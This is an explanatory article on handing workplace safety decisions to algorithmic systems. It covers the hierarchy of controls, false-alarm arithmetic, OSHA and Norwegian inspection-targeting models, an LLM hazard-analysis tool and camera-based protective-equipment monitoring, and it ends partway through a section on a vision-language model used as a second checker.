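# Delegating Occupational Safety Decisions to Algorithmic Systems

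## What it means to hand a workplace safety decision to a machine

Occupational safety and health aims to prevent injuries and illnesses caused by work. Much of it consists of decisions about exposure to hazards, such as whether a crew may enter a trench, how fast a packing line runs, or whether a driver has been awake too long to take another load. For most of industrial history, people made these decisions with help from simple devices such as machine guards and pressure valves. Employers now delegate some of them to software, which uses data from cameras, wearable sensors, vehicles, schedules and past accident records to produce a warning, a score, an instruction or a command to a machine.

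A delegated safety decision is a choice about a worker's exposure to harm that software makes, formally or in practice, in place of a person. A supervisor who approves every recommendation on a screen without looking into any of them has in practice handed the decision to the software. Safety authority is the narrower power to make people act, stop or face a penalty on safety grounds. A program that ranks building sites by predicted injuries lacks that power, but it may in practice decide which sites the safety manager visits.

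Estimates of how common these systems are vary considerably with who is asked. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers about algorithmic management, meaning software that takes over all or part of a manager's tasks. In the United States, 90% said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average was 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These figures are high because the definition is broad. It includes shift-scheduling programs, and only two of the fifteen tools on the list directly concern safety (one monitors fatigue or alertness, the other health and safety).

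*OSH Pulse 2025* (Belli and De Keulenaer, 2025), a telephone survey for the European Agency for Safety and Health at Work (EU-OSHA), found that 25% of EU workers knew of digital technology that supervised or monitored their work and behaviour. Fewer knew of technology that monitored noise, dust, gases and the like (18%) or their own heart rate, blood pressure or posture (7%). These are probably underestimates, because people can only report the monitoring they know about. In the same survey, 48% said that digital technology sets the speed or pace of their work. Pace affects injuries whether or not employers bought the software for safety reasons.

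### Who decides when there is no software

The duty holder is the person or firm legally responsible for keeping workers safe, usually the employer. Duty holders make the large, slow decisions, such as assessing risks, buying equipment, writing procedures and deciding how many people work each shift. Supervisors make the quick ones, such as halting a lift when the wind picks up, moving a tired worker off the saw, or ignoring a hazard they have noticed.

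A safety representative is a worker whom colleagues or a union choose to speak for them on safety and health. Representatives inspect workplaces, make complaints and take part in consultation. *Revolutionizing health and safety* (2025), from the United Nations' labour agency, the ILO, treats consultation as a requirement before employers introduce new technology, under the ILO's Convention No. 155. But only 35% of European workplaces that use digital technology consult employees about its effects on safety and health, up from 24% in 2019, according to EU-OSHA's *Prolonged sitting, psychosocial risks and digitalisation top workplace safety and health concerns*.

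State inspectors can enter a workplace, demand changes and, in many countries, stop the work, but they are seldom there. EU-OSHA compared its 2014, 2019 and 2024 surveys of enterprises and found that inspection visits had declined, while compliance with the law remained the main reason firms manage safety. Inspectors' influence seems to come mostly from the rules and the possibility of a visit.

Finally, many legal systems let workers refuse a task they reasonably believe puts them in serious danger, though the conditions vary. Maintworld's *Labour Shortages Now a Structural Risk to Workplace Safety, EU-OSHA Warns* lists protection of this right among the measures EU-OSHA considers essential where employers are short of staff. The right has a practical basis as well as a moral one, because a worker on a ladder, for example, is often the only person who can feel it move.

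Several people can stop a dangerous job, each of them knows something the others don't, and anyone can ask them for their reasons. Software mostly takes over the supervisor's tasks of watching, reminding, pacing and reprimanding workers. The employer's legal duty doesn't change, but 28% of the managers in the OECD survey who use such tools reported unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong, which was their most common complaint.

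### The hierarchy of controls

Safety professionals rank protective measures in a standard order, the hierarchy of controls. CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency, has five levels. A warehouse where forklift trucks run among people on foot can serve as the example:

1. Elimination removes the hazard. A conveyor moves the pallets and the trucks go.
2. Substitution swaps in something safer, such as slow hand-guided pallet trucks.
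3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people, here with steel barriers between trucks and walkways.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, speed limits and one-way aisles.
5. Personal protective equipment is what the worker wears, in this case a high-visibility vest.

The ranking depends on how much effort each measure requires from people. A barrier works even when everybody is tired, but a speed limit works only as long as drivers keep to it and supervisors enforce it. CDC says the bottom two levels need significant and continuing effort from workers and supervisors.

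Monitoring workers ranks low in this order. A camera that spots a missing hard hat is an administrative control that enforces protective equipment, and it does nothing about the objects overhead. Software that schedules and paces work belongs on the same level, since CDC's examples of administrative controls include rest breaks, job rotation and line speeds. The ILO calls smart protective equipment (ordinary gear with sensors added) a last resort and warns that it may encourage people to tolerate risks that should have been removed. One of its examples is a system for construction workers in Hong Kong that sends a smartphone alert when the wearer bends dangerously. The ILO points out that bad posture can come from fatigue, work pressure or an earlier injury, none of which the worker who gets the alert may be able to control.

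Digital tools tend to fall in the lower levels of the hierarchy of controls. *Industry 4.0-Compliant Occupational Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Prevention*, a review of work-related lung disease, placed all the networked systems it discussed in the lowest three levels, meaning that none removed or replaced a hazard.

A sensor can still lead to stronger controls in two ways. First, it can be connected to the machine. *Decision support framework for prioritizing labor protection measures to enhance workplace safety* counts automatic shut-off among engineering controls because it does not depend on anyone's behaviour. A sensor that sounds a buzzer is therefore an administrative control, but it becomes an engineering control when wired to the brakes. Second, people can use the data to change the work. In a 12-month trial on a British high-speed railway project, described by the ILO, smart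 ear defenders measured the noise reaching workers' ears and revealed noise risks that nobody had recognised. Changes based on these data helped halve overall noise exposure.

### Four degrees of delegation

Software can take more or less of a decision. It can inform, recommend, decide unless a person objects, or act alone. The forklift shows the difference, and some rough arithmetic helps. Suppose the truck travels at 3 metres per second, a little under 11 km/h, and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. It then needs 2.25 metres to stop once the brakes are on. A driver who takes a second and a half to notice and react uses up another 4.5 metres first. (The numbers are illustrative, and a loaded truck may do worse.)

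When the system **informs**, a sensor on the truck detects a tag on the pedestrian's vest and a buzzer sounds. The driver then judges whether to act, which may not be necessary if the pedestrian is behind a barrier. The warning is useful only if it sounds when the truck is at least 6.75 metres from the pedestrian.

A display that **recommends** shows the driver a course of action, such as "slow down and give way". The driver still does the braking, but the system has already assessed the situation and selected a response. The driver's freedom to disagree depends on what happens afterwards. If the truck logs every ignored recommendation and a manager reads the log, the recommendation is close to an order.

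When the system **decides unless a person objects**, the truck signals that it will brake in two seconds, and the driver can cancel. If the driver does nothing, which counts as consent, the truck travels 6 metres during the countdown and 2.25 metres while braking, so the system has to detect a pedestrian at least 8.25 metres away.

When the truck **acts alone**, it brakes at once, and the driver has no cancel button. It can stop within 2.25 metres, leaving aside the sensor's own delay. The reason for delegating this far is to brake sooner, but nobody present can stop a wrong decision, including one that tips a load.

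The arrangement with a human veto needs the most distance because the truck keeps getting closer while the person decides. The sensor must therefore react to people further away, most of whom were never going to step in front of the truck. This problem disappears for slow decisions, such as a proposed disciplinary letter that a manager has a week to reverse. But it is doubtful whether the manager will really check, because people tend to follow a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, which is known as automation bias.

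Most systems now in use belong to the milder degrees. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, found that most current algorithmic management assists or augments human managers without fully automating their decisions, though it often makes work more intense. It added that tools not designed for management can end up performing management functions. One device can operate at two degrees at once. The forklift's buzzer only informs the driver, but if the event that triggers it also feeds a score that automatically books the driver for retraining, no human makes that second decision. The ILO describes this kind of drift, in which a system that began as a safety measure reports on workers' behaviour and may go on to issue automated reprimands.

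### Counting injuries

To tell whether any of this makes people safer, one needs a measure of harm that allows for the size of the workforce. The usual one is the injury rate, the number of recorded injuries per 100 full-time workers a year:

injury rate = recorded injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 in the injury rate formula is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. If a warehouse has 150 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 300,000 hours in total. With 6 recorded injuries, the rate is 6 × 200,000 ÷ 300,000 = 4.0.

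A rate based on so few injuries is unreliable, since one more would raise it from 4.0 to 4.7. If injuries happen at random around a steady average of six a year, the yearly count will fall outside the range of four to eight in about three years out of ten, even if the danger stays the same. So if a single site installs a new system and its rate drops from 4.0 to 2.7, that is only weak evidence that the system made the site safer.

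Recorded injuries also undercount real ones. Workers leave injuries unreported because they fear discipline, could lose a bonus that depends on an injury-free month, or expect to recover soon and don't want to fill out a form. Employers have reasons to leave cases out, since a high rate can raise insurance costs, lose contracts and attract inspectors. American rules also exclude injuries that need only first aid. If the warehouse above really had 8 injuries and recorded 6, its true rate was 5.3. Safety software is hard to study because it can change how many injuries are recorded. Cameras may reveal injuries that would once have gone unreported, which raises the rate. Workers who expect an automatic penalty may hide more injuries, which lowers the rate while the danger stays the same.

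Work also causes harm that does not occur as a countable event. Among the EU workers whom Belli and De Keulenaer surveyed, 6% reported an accident or injury from work in the past year, but 28% reported bone, joint or muscle problems and 29% stress, depression or anxiety that work had caused or made worse. Much of what researchers fear from AI at work is harm of this kind. In *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, Schulte, Kander and colleagues (2026) reviewed 216 sources on the hazards of AI to workers, of which 99 dealt with stress, fatigue and the intensification of work and 27 with physical trauma. They caution that these counts reflect what people have chosen to write about, not the size of each danger. Still, an injury rate would capture very little of the harm described in those 99 sources.

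### Judging the alarms

An injury rate describes a workplace, but judging a detection system takes four other quantities. The base rate is how often the event being detected occurs. Sensitivity is the share of real hazards or violations that the system flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

Vendors and researchers often quote sensitivity, or something close to it. The ILO cites a wearable device for construction sites that detected falls from height and alerted the right people with 100 per cent accuracy. That is a good result for falls, but a site manager would also want to know how often the device calls an ambulance when no one has fallen, for example when a worker jumps off a tailgate.

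Back in the warehouse, suppose trucks and pedestrians come near each other 10,000 times a month and 100 of these encounters are really dangerous, a base rate of 1%. The system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which sounds excellent. It flags 90 of the 100 dangerous encounters and misses 10. But 5% of the 9,900 harmless ones also set it off, and that makes 495 false alarms. Of 585 flags, 90 are correct, so the precision is about 15%. In general:

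precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Precision, the share of a system's alerts that are correct, depends mostly on the base rate, the share of encounters that are dangerous. At a blind corner where one encounter in ten is dangerous, the same system's precision is 67%. Accuracy, the share of all cases a system gets right, hides the problem. In the original warehouse, where 1% of encounters are dangerous, a broken sensor that never flags anything would be right 99% of the time.

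False alarms matter more when more of the decision is delegated. If the system only sounds a buzzer, 495 false alarms a month will irritate drivers, who will probably learn to ignore it. If it brakes automatically, they become 495 needless emergency stops, many with a load on the forks. The employer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold at which the system reacts. If specificity rises to 99% and sensitivity falls to 70%, false alarms drop to 99 a month, but missed dangerous encounters rise from 10 to 30. Whoever sets the threshold, as often a vendor engineer as someone on site, is making a safety decision for every pedestrian in the building.

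## Predicting where injuries will happen

Some safety systems estimate where people will get hurt in the coming months or years so that someone can act beforehand, whereas a forklift sensor reacts to a danger that is already present. The best evidence on predictive systems comes from government inspectorates, which can visit only a small share of the workplaces they oversee and must choose which ones.

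Officials gather records on each workplace, typically its past injuries, past inspections, industry, size and finances. A program searches earlier years for patterns that linked such records to later injuries or violations, then applies those patterns to this year's records to give every workplace a risk score. The agency inspects the highest-scoring workplaces first and continues down the list until the budget runs out. The ranking is therefore a delegated safety decision, because it determines which workplaces go without a visit even though no official chooses them individually.

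### A lottery among dangerous workplaces

The score can be very simple. From 1999 to 2014, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ranked workplaces by the injury rates their employers reported, in a program called Site-Specific Targeting. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, used the program to measure what inspections achieve and what better targeting could add.

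Every year OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces with at least 40 employees in hazardous industries. It put the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. For every 100 workers, workplaces on the primary list averaged 12.8 injuries a year that led to days off, restricted duties or a transfer, compared with 2.3 in American private firms overall. Most local offices could not visit every workplace on their lists, so each office entered the number of visits it could manage into OSHA's software, which picked that many workplaces at random.

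The lottery rationed visits, and because it picked workplaces at random, it also created an experiment. Johnson and colleagues compared 6,977 cases in which the lottery picked a workplace with 9,164 in which it did not, using the lists from 2001 to 2010. Over half were factories, and most of the rest were warehouses, transport firms, wholesalers and nursing homes. The inspector arrived unannounced, explained that the site had a high injury rate, walked through it looking for hazards and discussed any violations with management. Inspections usually led to fines.

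On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries, meaning those that cause days away from work, over the next five years, a fall of 9%. This estimate adjusts for the fact that offices did not keep strictly to the lottery. After four years, inspectors had visited 78% of the workplaces it picked and 28% of the others. Before adjustment, serious injuries were only about 3.5% lower in the group the lottery picked, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Since the lottery raised the chance of a visit by only about 50 percentage points, the effect of a visit must be roughly twice as large. Dividing gives 7%, and the researchers' fuller calculation gives 9%.

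The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from the headline. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, summarised the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, which covered four years instead of five. In that analysis, being picked for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and each inspection prevented 0.8 injuries. That estimate does not account for the unpicked workplaces that inspectors visited anyway, so it is probably too low. Arnold Ventures called the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

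Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. Workplaces with injury rates just above the cut-off for the primary list had fewer serious injuries the following year than those just below it. An earlier California study, described in The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, found that injury rates fell 9.4% after random inspections. The evidence that inspections prevent some injuries at dangerous workplaces seems fairly strong.

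Inspections are also cheap, at about $3,400 each for OSHA. Johnson and colleagues put the social cost of one serious injury at about $53,500, so preventing even 0.8 injuries per inspection, the low estimate, is worth about $43,000 before subtracting what employers spent to fix the hazards.

### Most dangerous or most responsive

A regulator that wants to prevent as many injuries as possible should inspect the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries, which may not be where the most injuries happen. For example, a foundry might have 30 serious injuries over five years whether or not an inspector visits, because its managers have already made the changes a visit would prompt. A furniture factory might have 20 without a visit, but its saws lack guards, and a visit would prevent four. Ranking the two by expected injuries would send the inspector to the foundry, even though visiting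 the factory would prevent more injuries.

Johnson and colleagues built a model for each approach. To predict danger, they trained a Super Learner, which combines several prediction methods, to estimate how many serious injuries each workplace would have, using workplaces that the lottery had not selected. The inputs included injury rates from the previous three years, hours worked, the industry's average rate, earlier inspections and complaints, the age of the business and a score for how promptly it paid its bills.

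They used a causal forest to predict benefit. It sorts workplaces into many small groups with similar traits and, within each group, compares injuries at workplaces the lottery picked with injuries at those it didn't. The difference estimates how much a visit helps that kind of workplace. The researchers trained both models on a random half of the data, tested them on the other half and repeated this 250 times.

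With the same number of inspections, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces with the largest predicted benefit. Visiting those with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. Either rule would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade. In a harder test, the researchers trained the models on earlier years and applied them to the lists from 2007 to 2010. Ranking by predicted injuries then did slightly better than ranking by predicted benefit, but the difference was within the margin of error.

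The rules probably came out so close because the number of injuries varies far more between workplaces than the percentage that a visit prevents. If a visit prevents 9% everywhere, it prevents 5.4 injuries at a site expecting 60 and 0.9 at a site expecting 10. A visit to the smaller site would have to prevent 54% of its injuries to match the larger one, and few small sites are likely to respond that strongly.

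Some of the gain seems to have come from using the number of injuries, as both models did, instead of the injury rate, which OSHA used to rank workplaces. A plant with 60 workers and a rate of 15 injuries per 100 workers has 9 injuries a year, while one with 800 workers and a rate of 8 has 64. OSHA's rule put the small plant first. Counting injuries puts the large plant first and will usually prevent more harm in total, but it makes an inspection less likely for workers at the small plant, who face nearly twice the risk. Whether to prevent the most harm overall or prioritize the workers at greatest risk is a question of fairness that better predictions cannot settle.

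A practical advantage of ranking workplaces by danger is that people can check the predictions. Injuries at an uninspected workplace eventually show up in its records, and the predictions accounted for 68% of the variation in injuries between such workplaces. The researchers could not check predicted benefits in the same way, because nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without a visit. A regulator that cares about explaining its choices to employers might reasonably accept slightly less benefit in return for predictions it can check.

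Changing who gets inspected could also change how other firms behave, because a firm that works more safely for fear of a visit may take less care if visits move elsewhere. Johnson and colleagues looked for this effect at the cut-offs, where the chance of an inspection jumped by about 30 percentage points. Among workplaces that inspectors did not end up visiting, those just above the cut-off had no fewer injuries than those just below it. But OSHA didn't tell workplaces that they were on the list, and the cut-off usually moved from year to year. A published formula that stayed the same might affect behaviour more, in either direction.

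The twofold gain comes from a simulation, and the researchers only reordered workplaces already on OSHA's lists. OSHA had adopted neither rule by February 2024, when Johnson and colleagues urged it in The Regulatory Review to use machine learning. They wrote that the agency still tended to rely on past injury rates.

### Norway's prediction index

Norway's labour inspectorate, Arbeidstilsynet, uses a prediction model to choose which workplaces to inspect. The agency supervises over 220,000 enterprises, according to EU-OSHA's *Norwegian Labour Inspectorate's risk-based-strategy* (2024), and by its own count carried out 14,380 inspections in 2025, enough to reach about one enterprise in fifteen. According to Arbeidstilsynet's *Signal nr. 1 2024* (2024), the "prediction index" uses traits such as finances, size, industry and earlier inspections to calculate the risk that an inspector will find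 violations.

The index predicts rule violations, whereas OSHA's ranking used injuries. The index also has less influence than OSHA's lottery did over which enterprises are inspected, because visits depend partly on tip-offs, official reports and inspectors' expertise, and inspectors can pass over an enterprise with a high score.

Published evaluations are limited. EU-OSHA's *The future role of big data and machine learning* concluded that the tool appeared to identify high-risk companies quite precisely. Flogard and Mengshoel, in *A Dataset for Efforts Towards Achieving the Sustainable Development Goal*, reported that violations are far more common in organisations that inspectorates select with machine learning. Flogard works for Arbeidstilsynet, so this is partly the agency's view of its own methods. The finding also concerns violations, and no study comparable to the American one has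 measured whether the index leads to fewer injuries in Norway.

The agency's own statistics don't show whether the index works. *Arbeidstilsynets inspektørvurdering* (Ekle, 2025), by an analyst at the agency, reports that inspectors rated 96% of the 17,578 workplace choices they assessed from 2023 and 2024 as good. But inspectors largely choose the workplaces themselves, and Ekle notes that the question may in effect ask them to confirm their own choice. Another possible measure is the share of visits that uncover a violation. It was 74% in those two years, the same as across the 63,634 inspections from 2012 to mid-2019 that Flogard and Mengshoel collected. The match offers no sign of progress, but it doesn't show that the index has failed either, because inspectors' checklists and priorities may have changed in between.

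A 74% base rate of violations makes prediction hard for a different reason than the rarity of injuries does. A model that always predicts a violation is right about three times in four, which leaves a more sophisticated model little room to do better. Flogard reported in a doctoral thesis that good accuracy was hard to reach even with the best methods. Violations also vary in severity. In the inspections Ekle analysed, inspectors judged the findings less serious in 54% of cases, serious in 41% and very serious in 5%. A model trained only on whether an inspector found a violation will treat a faulty employment contract and an unguarded press as the same outcome.

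Tests on old data may also mislead. In *Creating Explainable Dynamic Checklists via Machine Learning to Ensure Decent Working Environment*, Flogard, Mengshoel and colleagues had seven inspectors carry out 69 inspections with checklists that a program generated for each workplace. The inspectors found more violations than with their ordinary checklists, but the results differed significantly from what tests on past inspections had predicted. The trial covered checklists rather than the index, but the same doubt applies to any ranking not yet tried on real visits.

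### What the records leave out

Prediction systems can only use recorded injuries. Suppose two warehouses each have 200 workers and 20 injuries a year. The first records all 20, a rate of 10 per 100 workers. The second discourages reporting and records only 8, a rate of 4. Under OSHA's 2008 rules, which put workplaces with a rate of 7 or more on one of its inspection lists, only the first would have risked a visit. A machine-learning model trained on these records would extend the error to other workplaces, because it would treat the second warehouse's other traits as signs of safety. Testing the model wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test would use the same records.

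The Center for Progressive Reform's 2013 article *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* called dangerous firms with wrongly low injury rates "wolves". It said OSHA's targeting failed to find them while sending inspectors to many firms that complied fully. Johnson and colleagues summarise research on gaps in American injury records. Younger workers and workers in states with less generous compensation report fewer of their injuries, and small employers report fewer to OSHA. Acute injuries such as amputations are recorded fairly reliably, but chronic ones such as carpal tunnel syndrome often aren't.

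It is hard to say how much this distorted the OSHA study. OSHA's audits found little misreporting, and firms' rates did not cluster suspiciously just below the cut-offs. But the audits compared what employers told OSHA with the employers' own injury logs, so they would miss any injury that a worker never mentioned. The twofold gain also does not help find employers that underreported injuries, most of whom were never on the lists. As a partial remedy, OSHA each year added some workplaces that had not answered the survey or had reported very low rates, to check whether their data were reliable.

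Flogard and Mengshoel see under-reporting as a reason not to target inspections using injury records. Violation records don't depend on employers' reporting, because inspectors establish the violations. But these records exist only for workplaces that have been inspected, so using them to choose where to inspect next creates a feedback loop.

If two industries both have violations at 60% of workplaces, and inspectors make 900 visits to the first and 100 to the second, the records will show about 540 violations in the first and 60 in the second. A model that uses the number of past violations will rank the first industry as far more dangerous. Inspectors who follow that ranking will visit the first industry more and find more violations there. Using the percentage of visits that find violations helps, but the second industry's percentage is less certain because it is based on fewer visits.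 The model has no violation data for an industry that inspectors never visit.

Inspectors differ in how strict they are. The City of Chicago has used a model since 2015 to decide which restaurants to inspect first. *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) describes a simulation in which the model found restaurants with critical violations seven days earlier on average. According to *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (2021), the model's inputs include past violations and the group of inspectors making the visit. A restaurant's risk score therefore depends partly on who inspects it, and one visit from a strict inspector may raise its later scores.

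One simple way to weaken the loop is to take recently inspected workplaces off the list, as OSHA's program did for two years after a full inspection (three from 2009). A more thorough remedy is to choose some workplaces at random instead of with the model. If Arbeidstilsynet reserved 5% of its inspections, about 720 a year, for randomly chosen enterprises, it could estimate how common violations are across all enterprises to within about four percentage points. It could also compare the index's hit rate with that of random selection. The American researchers could measure the effect of inspections only because OSHA's software had been choosing workplaces at random.

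### From workplaces to single shifts

Employers would like to know which worker will get hurt today, as well as which site is dangerous. Predicting individual injuries is much harder because any one worker is rarely hurt on a given day.

A workforce with an injury rate of 4.0, the same as in the warehouse example above, has 16 serious injuries per 100,000 shifts, since 100 full-time workers put in about 25,000 shifts a year. If a program flagged dangerous shifts in advance with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, which would be remarkably good, it would flag about 13 of the 16 shifts that end in injury. It would also wrongly flag 5% of the other 99,984, or 4,999 shifts. Only about one flag in 390 would be correct.

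The odds are only slightly better at more dangerous workplaces. The table shows the same program at the average injury rates that Johnson and colleagues give for American firms and for OSHA's lists.

| Workforce | Injuries per 100 workers a year | Injuries per 100,000 shifts | Correct flags | All flags | One correct flag in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US private firms | 2.3 | 9 | 7 | 5,007 | 680 |
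| Example above | 4.0 | 16 | 13 | 5,012 | 390 |
| OSHA's secondary list | 7.0 | 28 | 22 | 5,021 | 220 |
| OSHA's primary list | 12.8 | 51 | 41 | 5,038 | 120 |

In the example, specificity would have to reach about 99.99% for half the flags to be correct. That seems out of reach, because whether someone gets hurt on a given day depends on things no record contains, such as a dropped wrench or a glance in the wrong direction.

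In a warehouse with 150 workers, the program would flag seven or eight people every working day. If the manager sent them home, nearly all of them would lose a day's pay even though they would not have been injured. A flagged shift is 16 times as dangerous as the average one, so a very small precaution, such as a short word before work or a second person on a heavy lift, might be worth taking, but anything that reduces the worker's pay or harms their reputation would not be.

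Ranking workplaces avoids most of this trouble, even with similar data. Injuries that are rare in a single shift add up over a year and a whole workforce. The unpicked workplaces in the OSHA study averaged 4.6 serious injuries a year, so the task was to predict how many injuries a workplace would have, and rarely whether it would have any. The agency also has a fixed number of visits to make, so it only needs to put workplaces in a sensible order. The researchers' predictions were typically off by 3.8 injuries a year, a large error against an average of 4.6, but the order was good enough to double the estimated benefit. Finally, a wrong choice does little harm. An inspector who goes to the 50th most dangerous workplace instead of the 10th will still find hazards there, and correcting them protects everyone on the site for years.

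### Learning from accident reports

Many firms, particularly in construction, have thousands of written accident reports. A program can extract the circumstances of each accident, such as a ladder, a wet surface or a heavy load, and relate them to what happened. But the reports are of limited use for predicting the risks of a single task, because they leave out the times when the task was done without an accident. Flogard and Mengshoel make the same complaint about OSHA's public data on violations, which don't record the rules that workplaces followed.

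Suppose that 200 of a builder's incident reports mention ladders and 50 mention angle grinders, and that crews used ladders on 400,000 shifts and grinders on 20,000. The risk per shift was five times higher with grinders, even though ladders appear in four times as many reports. A model trained only on the reports cannot show this difference. It can estimate what kind of injury is likely if something goes wrong, which helps a foreman decide what to warn a crew about. Estimating how likely something is to go wrong also requires records of ordinary days.

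Large language models have made such reports easier to use because they can work with free text. In *HARNESS*, Das, Wiggins and colleagues (2025) describe a system they built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy. It reads a plan for hazardous work and writes a report on what could go wrong, drawing on 65,107 documents from 1990 to 2024, including incident reports, injury records and lessons learned.

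A planner submits the work plan, and a language model (GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced) summarises it and breaks it into search queries. The system converts the queries and the stored passages into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. It retrieves the passages closest to the queries and ranks them again with a more careful comparison. Other components then list possible failures with their causes and effects, check whether the plan has a control for each hazard, and match the recommendations to the laboratory's safety policies. The planner and other experts review the result and can correct it.

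In the terms used earlier, HARNESS informs and recommends. It produces a report for every plan and does not score shifts or workers, so large numbers of false flags are not a problem in the same way. The risk is that the report leaves out a hazard and the planner doesn't notice because it looks thorough.

The published tests provide little evidence about that risk. In one, Das and colleagues checked answers to 100 questions about 15 incident documents, and the best of four search models answered 75% correctly. In another, people judged the relevance of documents the system had retrieved for five work plans. Of the top five documents for each plan, 92% were relevant, but these relevant documents were only about a quarter of those the researchers had identified. Searching by the plan's title alone found one fewer relevant document among the 25.

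Finally, GPT-4 graded 20 of the finished reports on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave them 5 for accuracy but only 3 for completeness and 3 for specificity to the job. Das and colleagues concluded that the system had caught the major hazards but missed some that were particular to a facility. Even these scores came from a generous test, because one OpenAI model was grading text written by another and had only the work plan to compare it with, not a list of the hazards actually present.

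Das and colleagues did not measure how accurate the forecasts are, how far experts agree with them or whether they speed up decisions, leaving that to future work. They also reported no injury outcomes and did not compare the system with planners working without it. Their archive would allow a fairly direct test. Researchers could give the system only documents from before a certain date, feed it work plans from after that date and count how often its reports included the hazard that later hurt someone. The same count for an experienced planner working alone would show whether the system adds anything. The test would also need plans for jobs that ended without incident, or it would have the same flaw as the accident reports.

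## Detecting unsafe conduct with cameras and wearable sensors

Much of the appeal of cameras and body-worn sensors on building sites and in factories, mines and warehouses is that they also record the days without accidents, which accident reports leave out. A safety officer may pass a scaffold twice a day, while a camera covers it for the whole shift. Fan and Authried (2026), in *Making safety tech work*, describe software that uses ordinary security cameras to detect missing protective equipment, hazardous behaviour and people too close to machinery. They also describe a crowded market in which buyers have little idea what safety results to expect.

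### From a video frame to a worker's record

Suppose a bricklayer on the third floor of a building site takes off her helmet in view of a camera. Software can turn this into an alert in seven steps. Most of the details below come from *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (Sriram, Mokaria and Singh, 2026), which describes a system the three built at the University of Maryland.

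1. The camera records video, and the software picks out frames to analyse. The Maryland system takes every third frame from wall-mounted cameras.
2. A detector, which is a neural network trained on labelled photographs, draws boxes around people, helmets, vests and gloves. It gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. Sriram and colleagues keep everything that scores at least 0.15, a deliberately low threshold, and rely on later steps to remove mistakes.
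3. The program matches equipment to people. A helmet belongs to the bricklayer if its centre lies inside the box around her, a rule that can go wrong when two people stand close together.
4. The program compares her equipment with a list of what she must wear. The list contains a helmet, so its absence is a possible violation.
5. A tracker follows her from frame to frame, and the program counts a violation only if no helmet turns up within a set period.
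6. A live system sends an alert, often to a supervisor's phone. The Maryland system runs after the shift ends and produces a report instead.
7. The program stores the event with the time, an image and a number for the worker. Sriram and colleagues keep one event per worker, per type of violation, per shift, and their report highlights repeat offenders.

In the fourth step, the software treats a helmet as missing when it fails to detect one, so a hidden helmet can look like a violation. The last two steps determine how much of the decision the employer has delegated. An alert only informs a supervisor, but if the stored events open a disciplinary case that goes ahead unless a manager closes it, the software makes the decision by default.

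### Why half the alerts can be wrong

Suppose cameras check whether each of 100 workers is wearing a helmet every 12 seconds through an eight-hour shift, for a total of 240,000 checks a day. If 1 check in 1,000 involves a real violation, 240 do. A system with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9% flags 216 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 239,760 checks with no violation, which adds about 240 false alerts, so only 47% of its flags are correct.

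A specificity of 99.9% is already hard to achieve. At 99%, false alerts rise to about 2,400 a day and precision falls to 8%. Precision also falls as the site gets safer. If the cameras reduce violations to 1 in 5,000 checks, a system with 99.9% specificity produces 43 correct flags a day and the same 240 false ones, a precision of 15%. Supervisors at safer sites therefore get less reliable alerts and have more reason to ignore them.

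One way to reduce false alerts is to wait for several apparent violations in a row. If errors were independent, the chance of three false readings in a row would be 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. The site would get a false alert about once every 4,000 working days.

A hood pulled over a helmet or low sun shining into the lens can cause several false readings in a row, so some false flags remain even if an alert requires three consecutive readings, taken 12 seconds apart. If the chance of a false reading is 0.001 and the next reading is also false 80% of the time, the chance of three in a row is 0.001 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.00064, and the rule reduces false flags only from 240 a day to about 154. If the detector's misses are random, all three readings will catch a violation 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which leaves about 175 correct flags and a precision of 53%. If the misses persist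 too, for example because a pillar hides the worker's head, the system keeps nearly all 216 correct flags and precision reaches 58%. In both cases, a helmet that comes off for less than 24 seconds never triggers an alert.

Merging repeated flags into one alert shortens the supervisor's list, but the remaining errors still fall on the same people in the same places, such as a man who wears a hood when it rains. If the stored events count towards discipline, he accumulates violations he didn't commit. An employer who looks for such patterns can often fix them cheaply by moving a camera or buying helmets in a brighter colour.

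### A language model as second checker

Sriram and colleagues tried to remove false flags with a vision-language model, an AI model that answers questions about images or video in text. When they asked the model only once, it confidently reported violations that the video didn't support, so they had it assess each minute of footage in three passes.

In the first pass, the model is prompted to act as a field inspector with six years' experience and write inspection notes from the raw video, without the detector's results. In the second pass, it acts as a chief safety officer with 24 years' experience and gets the video and the detector's marked-up frames, but not the first set of notes. In the third pass, it compiles the final list of violations from both sets of notes, the marked-up frames and the detector's scores, without the video. The prompt includes rules for handling disagreements.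 For example, if only the detector found a violation, the model should keep it when the score is at least 0.70 and drop it when the score is below 0.40.

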